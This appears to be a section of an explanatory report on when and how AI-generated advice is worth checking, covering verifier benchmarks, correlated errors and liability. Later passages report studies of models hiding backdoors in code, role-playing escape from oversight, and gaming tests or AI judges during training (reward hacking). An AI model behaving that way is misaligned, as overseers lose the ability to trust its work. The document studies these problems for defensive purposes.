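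That accuracy could disappear if authors learn what AI reviewers score highly. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

These models apply best when people choose whether to submit work, as with investment proposals or bids for a contract. They apply less well to a firm's own AI adviser, which does not produce more memos because the reviewer is tired, although managers may commission more if they learn that weak memos pass review.

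### When a check is worth the wait

A firm also has to consider how quickly it must decide. If it wants the best average result, it should check a piece of advice when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss from an error > price of the check + cost of delay

If the advice has a 2% chance of being wrong, the checker catches 60% of errors and an error costs $10,000, the check saves $120 on average (0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000). A check that costs $20 is then worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $100. A firm that loses $50 for every hour it waits could spend up to two hours on the check.

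A cheap AI checker can therefore be worth using when an expert is not. An expert who caught 95% of errors would save $190 on average, so a $200 review would lose money even if it took no time. Without an AI check, many small decisions would realistically go unchecked.

The result is sensitive to each number:

| Change to the example | Average saving | Checking pays until delay costs |
|---|---|---|
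| None | $120 | $100 |
| Checker catches only 30% of errors | $60 | $40 |
| Advice has a 0.2% chance of error | $12 | Never pays |
| An error costs $100,000 | $1,200 | $1,180 |
| Firm bears only a quarter of the loss | $30 | $10 |

The catch rate must be the share of this particular adviser's errors that the checker catches. A checker might catch 60% of errors in a general test but only 30% of those made by an adviser built on the same model as the checker.

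When an adviser becomes more accurate, checking its advice may no longer be worth the cost. In this example, even an instant check is not worth $20 once the chance of error falls below about 0.33%. Stopping is sensible if the adviser is that reliable, but the firm then loses the evidence it would need to notice a later rise in errors. The firm's estimate of the error rate may also be wrong from the start, as in Lijo's experiment, where the reviewer skipped most lookups after its instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one.

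False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the checker wrongly flags 14% of sound advice and each false alarm takes $100 of staff time to resolve, the average cost rises by about $14 per item. The check would then stop being worthwhile when delay costs about $86. A reviewer who spends longer on one memo also delays the others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites evidence that heavy workloads reduce oversight when AI errors need more scrutiny.

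If a decision is reversible, the firm can act first and check afterwards. Suppose checking afterwards prevents only half of the loss from each error it catches. The saving falls to $60, or $40 after paying for the check, but the firm avoids the cost of waiting. Acting first is better whenever that cost would exceed $60. It suits a software change that engineers can undo in minutes, but not the purchase of a factory.

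Skipping checks can also drive out careful producers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a market in which evaluators stop checking once the cost of checking exceeds its expected benefit. In this market, buyers then pay the same for careful and careless work, so careful producers leave and average quality falls. The rule for a single decision leaves out this longer-term loss.

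### How rivals and liability change the decision

A fast competitor raises the cost of delay. Suppose two suppliers use AI to price their bids, and replying first shifts $150 in expected profit from the slower supplier to the faster one. The advice and the check are the same as before, and delay has no other cost. If both suppliers check, neither is faster, and each gains $100 from the check. If only one skips the check, it gains $150, and the other loses $50 because it gains $100 from checking but loses $150 by replying second. If both skip, neither gains anything. Each supplier does better by skipping, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both checked.

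A checker that finishes in seconds could remove this problem, since a firm could check its work without falling behind other bidders. Customers could also remove it by setting a common deadline and giving no credit for earlier bids.

Catalini, Hui and Wu describe a similar trap for countries and AI laboratories that care about staying ahead of their rivals. If making AI safer slows its progress, each side invests less in safety than would be best for them jointly. A safety measure that did not slow anyone down would not create this dilemma. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini warns that firms under competitive pressure can build up hidden risk by skipping checks, and cites the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand.

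Liability affects how much of an error's cost a firm considers when deciding whether to check. If an error costs $10,000 but customers bear $7,500 of that, the firm will stop checking once delay costs it more than $10. If customers' losses are also counted, the check is worthwhile until delay costs $100. Making the firm pay for the full harm would remove this difference.

In the Catalini, Hui and Wu model, a firm sets its checking budget by weighing the cost of checks against its liability for unchecked work. The budget rises with liability and with the amount of AI the firm deploys. If the firm faces no liability, the budget falls to the minimum. Firms also check too little because others benefit from the tools and knowledge that their checking produces. The paper only sketches this part of the theory and leaves the full treatment for a later version.

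The paper predicts that some AI companies will respond by selling insured results, which it calls "liability as a service". A company that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to find out how often its checker misses them. For chains in which one agent delegates to another, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that each agent verify the work of the one below it, with liability passing up the chain. This creates a reason to check at every level, but each level adds cost and delay.

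Liability works best when people can show that the advice was wrong and caused a loss. They often can when faulty code takes down a website. If the car-parts memo wrongly advised the firm to stay out of Europe, the firm might never learn what it had missed. If it wrongly advised entry, the loss might not be clear until 2031, when the company that sold the advice may no longer exist. Two directors who disagree about the value of market share may not agree that there was a loss.

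A regulator could require a check before the firm acts, which avoids waiting for harm. But if the rule requires only proof that a check took place, the cheapest way to comply may be to use a checker that approves nearly everything.

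## Benchmark experiments on the cost, speed and strength of AI checkers

The value of a check depends on its cost, its speed and the share of the adviser's errors it catches. Researchers measure all three with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, mostly in maths, science and coding. In a typical experiment, an adviser writes many answers to the same problem, and a checker without access to the answer key chooses one. The researchers then count how often the chosen answer is right. A firm usually needs a verdict on one memo rather than a choice among several, so the cost figures apply to advice more directly than the accuracy figures do.

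### More answers or more checks

Choosing among many answers takes the least compute when done by majority vote, which picks the most common final answer without using a checker. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a reasoning checker, using the same amount of compute for each. In the paper's main test, from April 2025, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a small open model from 2024) answered problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. A copy of the same model, retrained as a checker, judged each answer up to 32 times, and the answer's score was the average of those verdicts.

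The comparison depends on counting the checker's work:

total cost = number of answers × (1 + 2 × checks per answer)

The comparison counts each check as two answers' worth of computing, because a check could be twice as long as an answer. Eight answers with 32 checks each therefore use as much computing as 520 unchecked answers. Earlier studies had compared the checker and the vote at the same number of answers. This made the checker look efficient, because it matches the vote with a quarter as many answers. When both methods had the same amount of computing, the vote did better at small budgets. The checker needed 8 times as much computing to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

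Checking helped more on harder problems. The vote stopped improving at about 128 answers, since extra answers do not help when the most common one is wrong. On the hardest MATH problems, the checker beat the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, a more advanced competition, it nearly doubled the vote's score but used 256 times as much computing. With QwQ-32B, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, the checker needed 4 times as much computing to match the vote and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

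Singhi and colleagues also found that the best number of answers grew with compute to the power of 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer grew with compute to the power of 0.39. With ten times the compute, it would therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many answers and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

A vote is much less useful for advice. It could count how many drafts of the car-parts memo answer yes or no, but it would not show which draft's reasoning is sound, and it would produce the wrong answer if most drafts failed to account for the export-only note. These experiments suggest that carefully checking a memo can cost at least as much as writing it.

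An unreliable checker also limits how much extra answers can help, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for this limit. Suppose an adviser is right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 66% of the time. If every problem is equally hard, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a right answer, but the system still submits a right one only about 66% of the time, and even a thousand attempts would not raise that figure. If the checker accepted only 10% of wrong answers, the limit would rise to 79%.

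Asking more judges can even lower the limit. If a majority of several judges accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the limit falls from 66% to 62%, because the share of wrong answers accepted has grown by a larger factor than the share of right ones. This can happen when some wrong answers convince most judges. Iyengar found this effect with real AI judges on maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

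Across seven benchmarks, Iyengar's method of planning from a small sample of labelled cases came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division of the budget. Every fixed rule for dividing it, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The study appeared in October 2026 but reused published outputs, some from much older models. A firm could copy the method by testing its adviser and checker on past cases whose outcomes it knows.

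### What a fast checker gives up

In October 2025, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues timed both kinds of checker in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. The adviser, which answered problems from AIME 2025, was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025. The reasoning checker, Heimdall, was the same size and judged each answer twice. The scoring checker had only 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a twentieth as many. All three ran on a single graphics processor.

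| Seconds per problem | 1 answer | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 273 | 1,434 | 5,514 |
| Scoring checker | 0.05 | 1.66 | 6.65 |
| Reasoning checker, two checks each | 552 | 3,423.7 | 13,161 |

For 32 answers, the scoring checker added about 0.1% to the time, while the reasoning checker took more than twice as long as the adviser. Model size explains only part of the difference. A scoring checker reads the answer in one pass, but a reasoning checker also writes its analysis one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

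The slow checker took about nine minutes to check a single answer twice, which may still be fast enough for many decisions. For a firm that loses $50 for every hour it waits, that delay costs less than $8. It would matter far more to a supplier competing with a rival to answer a customer within a minute.

The fast checker trades accuracy for speed. On AIME 2025, a single answer was right 51.9% of the time and a vote among 32 answers was right 66.6% of the time, but the answer the checker scored highest was right only 60.8% of the time. The checker overrated some unusual wrong answers, and a larger pool contains more of them. Its scores became useful when Montgomery and colleagues combined them with the vote, so that an answer needed both good scores and some support from other attempts. This raised accuracy to 69.1%. The combination beat the reasoning checker when the whole process had to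 finish within 22.5 minutes, but the reasoning checker did better with more time.

A score also helps a human reviewer less, because a 0.4 for the car-parts memo would not point the reviewer to the export-only note.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) shows how a weak checker can become less reliable when it chooses from a larger pool. In a deliberately small test, the researchers generated short programs from six arithmetic operations and trained a simple checker to score them by surface features, such as which operations appeared. A randomly chosen program passed about 8% of its tests. The program the checker scored highest out of 2,048 passed only 10%, fewer than its top choice out of 512. Running all 2,048 programs and keeping the best one produced a pass rate of 83%. In a further test with language models on two coding benchmarks, a weaker judge also became less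 reliable as the pool grew, while a stronger one held up better.

Choosing the programs with the highest scores was enough to favour mistakes that the checker could not detect, although nobody had designed the programs to fool it. The same could happen if a firm tells its adviser to keep redrafting a memo until the checker approves it, even if every draft is an honest attempt.

One way to save money is to use a cheap checker first and an expensive one only on the answers that score well. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) finds that the best number of candidate answers and expensive checks varies widely between problems. An easy problem may need a few candidates and one expensive check, while a hard one may need orders of magnitude more candidates and several expensive checks. A system that adjusts these numbers as it goes can therefore spend less than one that treats every problem alike.

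Checking less often while the adviser is working can also save computing. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how many steps of a maths solution an adviser wrote between checks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model that was strong for its size, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Checking every step gave slightly lower accuracy and used four times as much computing. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best on the same problems when every step was checked. With a large computing budget, using a strong checker on every second step worked better than using a weak one on every step.

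Some checks do not need a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for false citations, a task much closer to checking a business memo than competition maths is. Language models cost cents per citation, about a hundred times as much as rule-based lookup tools. Agents that searched for evidence cost two to five times as much as the language models, without a proportionate improvement in performance. One rule-based tool did about as well.

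False alarms are a particular problem when few citations are false. If 2% are false and a checker catches all of them but also flags 10% of the genuine ones, five out of six flags will be wrong. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends language models mainly where false citations are common or a person reviews the flags. In the car-parts memo, simple tools could check the citations and sums, leaving the reasoning checker for claims such as the one about long contracts.

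### Combining weak checkers

A firm could combine several poor checkers instead of buying one good one. Taking a simple majority vote wastes information, because some checkers are much better than others. Suppose half of all answers are right, and three checkers give correct verdicts 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. If the first accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the first verdict makes the odds 9 to 1 that the answer is right. Each rejection multiplies those odds by two-thirds, so the final odds are still 4 to 1 that the answer is right, even though most of the checkers rejected it.

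Weighting checkers this way requires knowing how accurate each one is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates this mostly from how often the checkers agree. If the three checkers in the example make independent mistakes, the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of answers, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Assuming all three do better than chance, these rates are enough to calculate their accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, discarding the least informative checkers and using known answers for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the adviser is right.

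Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Weaver 33 open checkers, some scoring models and others general language models used as judges. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, wrote 100 answers to each question in four maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
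| Average the scores of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among the answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between the vote and a perfect checker. It slightly outperformed o3-mini, an early 2025 reasoning model that scored 86.7% with a single attempt. But having 33 checkers judge 100 answers requires up to 3,300 verdicts per question. To reduce the computing required, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small scoring checker, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computing for checking. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the result applies to a checker that specialises in one kind of question.

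The estimates become unreliable when checkers share errors. If the two weaker checkers in the example make nearly the same mistakes and agree on 95% of answers, the same arithmetic gives estimated accuracies of 97% for them and only 58% for the good checker. Weaver is more reliable than this three-checker version because it uses many checkers and some known answers, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added checker helped less, because the checkers had similar biases on hard questions. A firm with market memos would have the further problem of needing some memos that it already knew to be right or wrong.

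### Which errors get past a checker

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined what makes a checker accept or reject an answer. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, all from 2024 and 2025, on about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each of the 15 models served as both adviser and checker, which gave 225 pairings.

Checkers nearly always accepted right answers to easy problems but raised more false alarms as problems got harder. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a checker that got a hard problem wrong would reject a right answer. In the hard group, 39.1% of false alarms involved a mistake of this kind. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

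The adviser's strength mainly affected how often the checker missed errors. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the checker, missed 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak advisers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

A better adviser can therefore make fewer errors without reducing leakage much. Suppose the weaker adviser is wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 20%. At the miss rates above, about 19% of the weaker adviser's answers would be wrong and pass the check, compared with 17% of the stronger one's. The firm still gains from using the stronger adviser, because far more of the answers that pass are right, but the checker catches few of the remaining errors.

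A more capable checker helped only in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On hard maths problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the adviser was strong, GPT-4o was little better than a model with 7 billion parameters, because both missed most of the adviser's errors. In such cases, choosing a checker from another model family may help more than choosing a larger one.

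Iyengar also found that stronger advisers' errors got past checkers more often in three coding benchmarks. For checkers that output a score, Iyengar traces this to the acceptance threshold. A threshold that suits a weak adviser is too lenient for a strong one, whose wrong answers also earn high scores. A firm that upgrades its adviser should therefore raise the threshold, although this will also reject more sound work.

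Newer models still miss many errors in difficult work. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which mathematicians with PhD-level training had already assessed. The benchmark favours plausible proofs on which an earlier checker had given inconsistent verdicts, so the models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary proofs.

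| Model | Score for writing undergraduate proofs | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Bad proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |

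Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly three times as good as gpt-oss-120b at writing proofs, but the two had almost the same error rates as checkers. A model's skill as an adviser therefore poorly predicts its skill as a checker. Models that raised few false alarms also missed the most errors, so the models differ partly in how strict they are.

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the bad proofs but correctly explained what was wrong with only 55.1% of them (last column). A wrong explanation can waste the time a checker is meant to save, because the reviewer will look for the flaw in the wrong place.

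Kong and colleagues reduced the errors with a specialised checker. They trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert assessments, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. If each run missed 60% of bad proofs independently, all eight would miss fewer than 2%. But a 5% chance of rejecting a good proof would likewise grow to 34%, so they also trained the model on about 1,200 repaired proofs to make it less likely to reject. On separate test proofs, their checker scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, well above GPT-5.5. For a new kind of advice, a firm would have to pay experts for similar assessments, and the experts would first have to agree on what counts as a fatal flaw.

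Checking programs can also be too strict or too lenient. *VerifierBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that check an AI agent's work. In one task from October 2026, the agent had to change the location in a user's profile. GPT-5.6-sol's program could not read the profile's format and rejected all six sound results. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six, but also accepted 12 of 18 faulty results, because it confirmed the new location without properly checking that the name and email address had stayed the same. Kimi K3's program did check them and accepted only two faulty results. One task is not enough to rank the models, but it illustrates a common risk in checking advice, that a checker will confirm the work did what the client asked but miss changes it should not have made.

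### Checking an adviser that tries to deceive

In the experiments so far, the advisers made honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a more capable model tries to defeat its checker. They treated oversight as a game and used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result:

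chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A player rated 200 points below the opponent wins about 24%, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They had models play four games against each other and estimated how a model's skill at each game, as checker or as opponent, changes with its general ability. From these trends they predicted how often a checker would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

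| Game | What the checker has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap | What it could stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right about a factual question | 51.7% | A director hearing two models argue for and against a plan |
| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent among six players by talking to them | 13.5% | Finding a dishonest model in a group of AI agents |
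| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Reviewing code from a model that might sabotage it |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Monitoring an agent over a long project |

The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. More capable judges did better in Debate, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. A firm could therefore benefit from upgrading the judge even if the debaters improve too.

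In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more from general ability than the checker did, mostly because stronger models more often wrote harmful code that worked. When the code worked, they were no better at hiding it.

The predictions allow for checking in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each both succeed only 49% of the time. The success rates were this low even though Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best odds, and the rates fall further as the overall gap in strength grows.

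These results apply to advisers that deceive on purpose, so they can't be used to predict how often a checker will miss an honest mistake in a market memo. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were following instructions to deceive. In Wargames, another model decided who had won. Pretending to escape is also much easier than escaping. The hidden code was often obvious to people, so they might have done better than the AI checkers. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, which is only a rough guide to ability.

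### Why a fixed checker stops working

An AI adviser can get past a checker without being instructed to deceive it. Developers often train models by rewarding work that passes a check, which also rewards any shortcut the check does not detect. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes this problem in the training of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

The paper, from June 2026, judges a checking signal by three qualities:

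- **Scalability** means that the signal is cheap enough to produce in the quantity needed.
- **Faithfulness** means that it reflects what the user wants rather than some narrower substitute.
- **Robustness** means that it stays accurate on varied work, including work by a model that is learning to exploit it.

The Qwen team argues that most checking methods have only two of three qualities: low cost, faithfulness to what users want, and robustness to exploitation. Software tests are cheap and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are cheap and can consider much more, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but too expensive to use at scale.

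A fixed checker is useful at first because many of the model's attempts are plainly bad. As the model improves, the checker may pass nearly everything and no longer separate good work from better work, or the model may find ways to pass the check without doing the task. The Qwen team concludes that developers have to keep improving the checker along with the model.

Its main experiment trained Qwen-Turbo, a smaller Qwen model, to repair faults in software. The original checker ran tests on the finished repair, and some repairs passed even though the model had taken a shortcut instead of working out the fault. The team added a monitor that examined the whole record of how the model had reached its answer and reduced the reward for suspicious successes. During training, an AI reviewer searched new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor did not yet detect, and the team added recurring ones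 to the monitor's list.

The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software faults.

| Share of all attempts | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by gaming the tests | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without gaming | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 percentage points, while honest successes rose by half. On test results alone, the better-trained model would have looked worse. However, the same kind of monitor was used both in training and to classify attempts as gaming. The known shortcuts nearly disappeared, but the model could have been using others that the monitor did not recognise.

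A model can also game a checker that looks at the wrong evidence. When an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The Qwen team then built a judge that clicked buttons, filled in forms and scored how the page behaved. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the pages improved. Similarly, a checker that opens the client's spreadsheet is less likely to reward length and polish than one that only reads the memo.

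Reddy M and Karmakar also found that updating the checker helps. When they trained a model against a fixed scoring checker, the checker's scores rose while the share of tests the model's code passed fell by 90%. When they regularly retrained the same checker on real test results for 10% of the model's work, the final code performed six times as well as with the fixed checker. Updating it with another AI model's verdicts instead of test results was less effective.

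A developer with test results can update a checker many times in one training run. The firm can't compare the car-parts forecasts with the outcome until 2031, and by then it will probably have replaced both the adviser and the checker several times. In the meantime, it could update the checker only on evidence such as missed restrictions, arithmetic errors and experts' opinions of the forecast. An adviser trained on that evidence would learn to satisfy the experts whether or not they were right.

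Clients' reactions provide evidence faster, and may be the best evidence available where people disagree about aims. The Qwen team calls users the most faithful checkers because they know what they wanted. It analysed more than half a million exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Silence often meant that the code worked and the engineer had moved on, but a client who accepts a market memo without comment may not have found the mistake yet.

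## Measurements of errors that advising and checking models share

Suppose an adviser gets 10% of its answers wrong. The checker always misses 30% of those errors because it would make the same mistakes itself. It misses 20% of the rest at random, so a second check might catch them. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The checker passes 30 of these every time and 14 of the other 70 by chance, so leakage is 44 in 1,000, or 4.4%.

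The firm could run the checker again on everything that passed. The same 30 errors would pass again, along with about 3 of the 14. In general:

leakage = error rate × (shared part + unshared part × miss rate^number of checks)

| Number of checks | Leakage if the models share 30% of errors | Leakage if they share none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.000001% |

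Repeating the check cannot bring leakage below 3%, the part that comes from errors the two models share. Halving that part would bring leakage to 3.2% with a single check, almost as low as with three runs of the original checker.

A firm that ignores shared errors will overestimate how much extra checks help. In this example, the checker misses 44% of the adviser's errors overall. If each run missed 44% independently, three runs would together miss 8.5%, and leakage would be 0.85%. Because the runs share errors, leakage after three runs is more than three times that.

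*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models errors that each have their own chance of fooling the checker. This is more realistic than assuming that every check misses the same errors or that checks miss errors independently. The errors that survive the first few checks are the ones most likely to fool the checker, so each further check removes a smaller share of those left. In one example, half of the answers are wrong and a check misses 30% of errors on average. If the misses were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between checks, the share is 4.7%. Checks also reject correct answers, so if more wrong answers than right ones pass nearly every time, repeated checking eventually makes the selection worse.

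The firm can detect the problem by running its checker twice on errors it already knows about. In the opening example, both runs would miss the same 33% of these errors, compared with 19% if the misses were independent. Han adds that the test has to use the adviser's own errors, since a checker can be excellent at catching other kinds.

A high miss rate alone does not prove that two models share blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the adviser may simply be strong, because a strong model's errors are subtler and harder for any checker to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. The cause determines whether the remedy is a more capable checker, for subtle errors, or a different one, for shared errors.

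### Programs that fail together

Software engineers debated shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system runs every version and takes the majority output. If three programs fail independently, each once in 1,000 runs, any given pair will fail together only once in a million runs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones and compared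 its output with that of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of these failures came from the same misunderstandings. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common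 ones. If so, an AI adviser that tests its own work before handing it over may also leave mainly the errors its checker would make.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small program and concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless.

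Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 trial cases. On the million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different developers made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

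Voting still helped, because it removed errors that only one program in a group made. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Each language had exactly 419 tests that two or more of its programs failed, so the worst groups were probably those in which two of the three programs shared a mistake, which voting could not remove.

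The same pattern appears in other programming tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting produced less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

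### How often models make the same mistake

A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the adviser's is similar to a vote, which compares several attempts at the same task. The checker will pass any wrong answer that it also reached. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from the results of tests given to many models.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Pairs drawn from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, did so 60% of the time on questions with four options, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models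 and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Suppose a checker also gets half of the questions the adviser answers incorrectly wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the adviser in 60% of those cases. It would then pass 30% of the adviser's errors, the same share as in the opening example.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but they seldom are. If one option is the answer someone gets by dropping a minus sign, models with nothing else in common may choose it. The reason for a shared error makes no difference to leakage. Knight and Leveson observed of their programs that failing together matters in operation, whatever the reason. But the reason does matter to a firm that hopes to fix the problem by buying a model from another developer, because that model might make the same error.

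Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but by only 2 points on HELM. Having the same underlying architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and about 13 points higher on HELM. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the two.

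Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made the correction in another way. Their measure, CAPA, keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means perfect agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that is 99% sure of an answer from one that is 51% sure.

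Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its own group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions produced slightly more similarity, but not enough to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether this similarity affects checking. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they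 note that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

Leakage can fall even as models' mistakes become more similar, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If an adviser's error rate fell from 10% to 4% while the share of its errors that the checker also makes rose from 30% to 50%, the floor on leakage would fall from 3% to 2%. The firm would be better off, but that floor would fall by only a third, compared with a 60% fall in the adviser's error rate.

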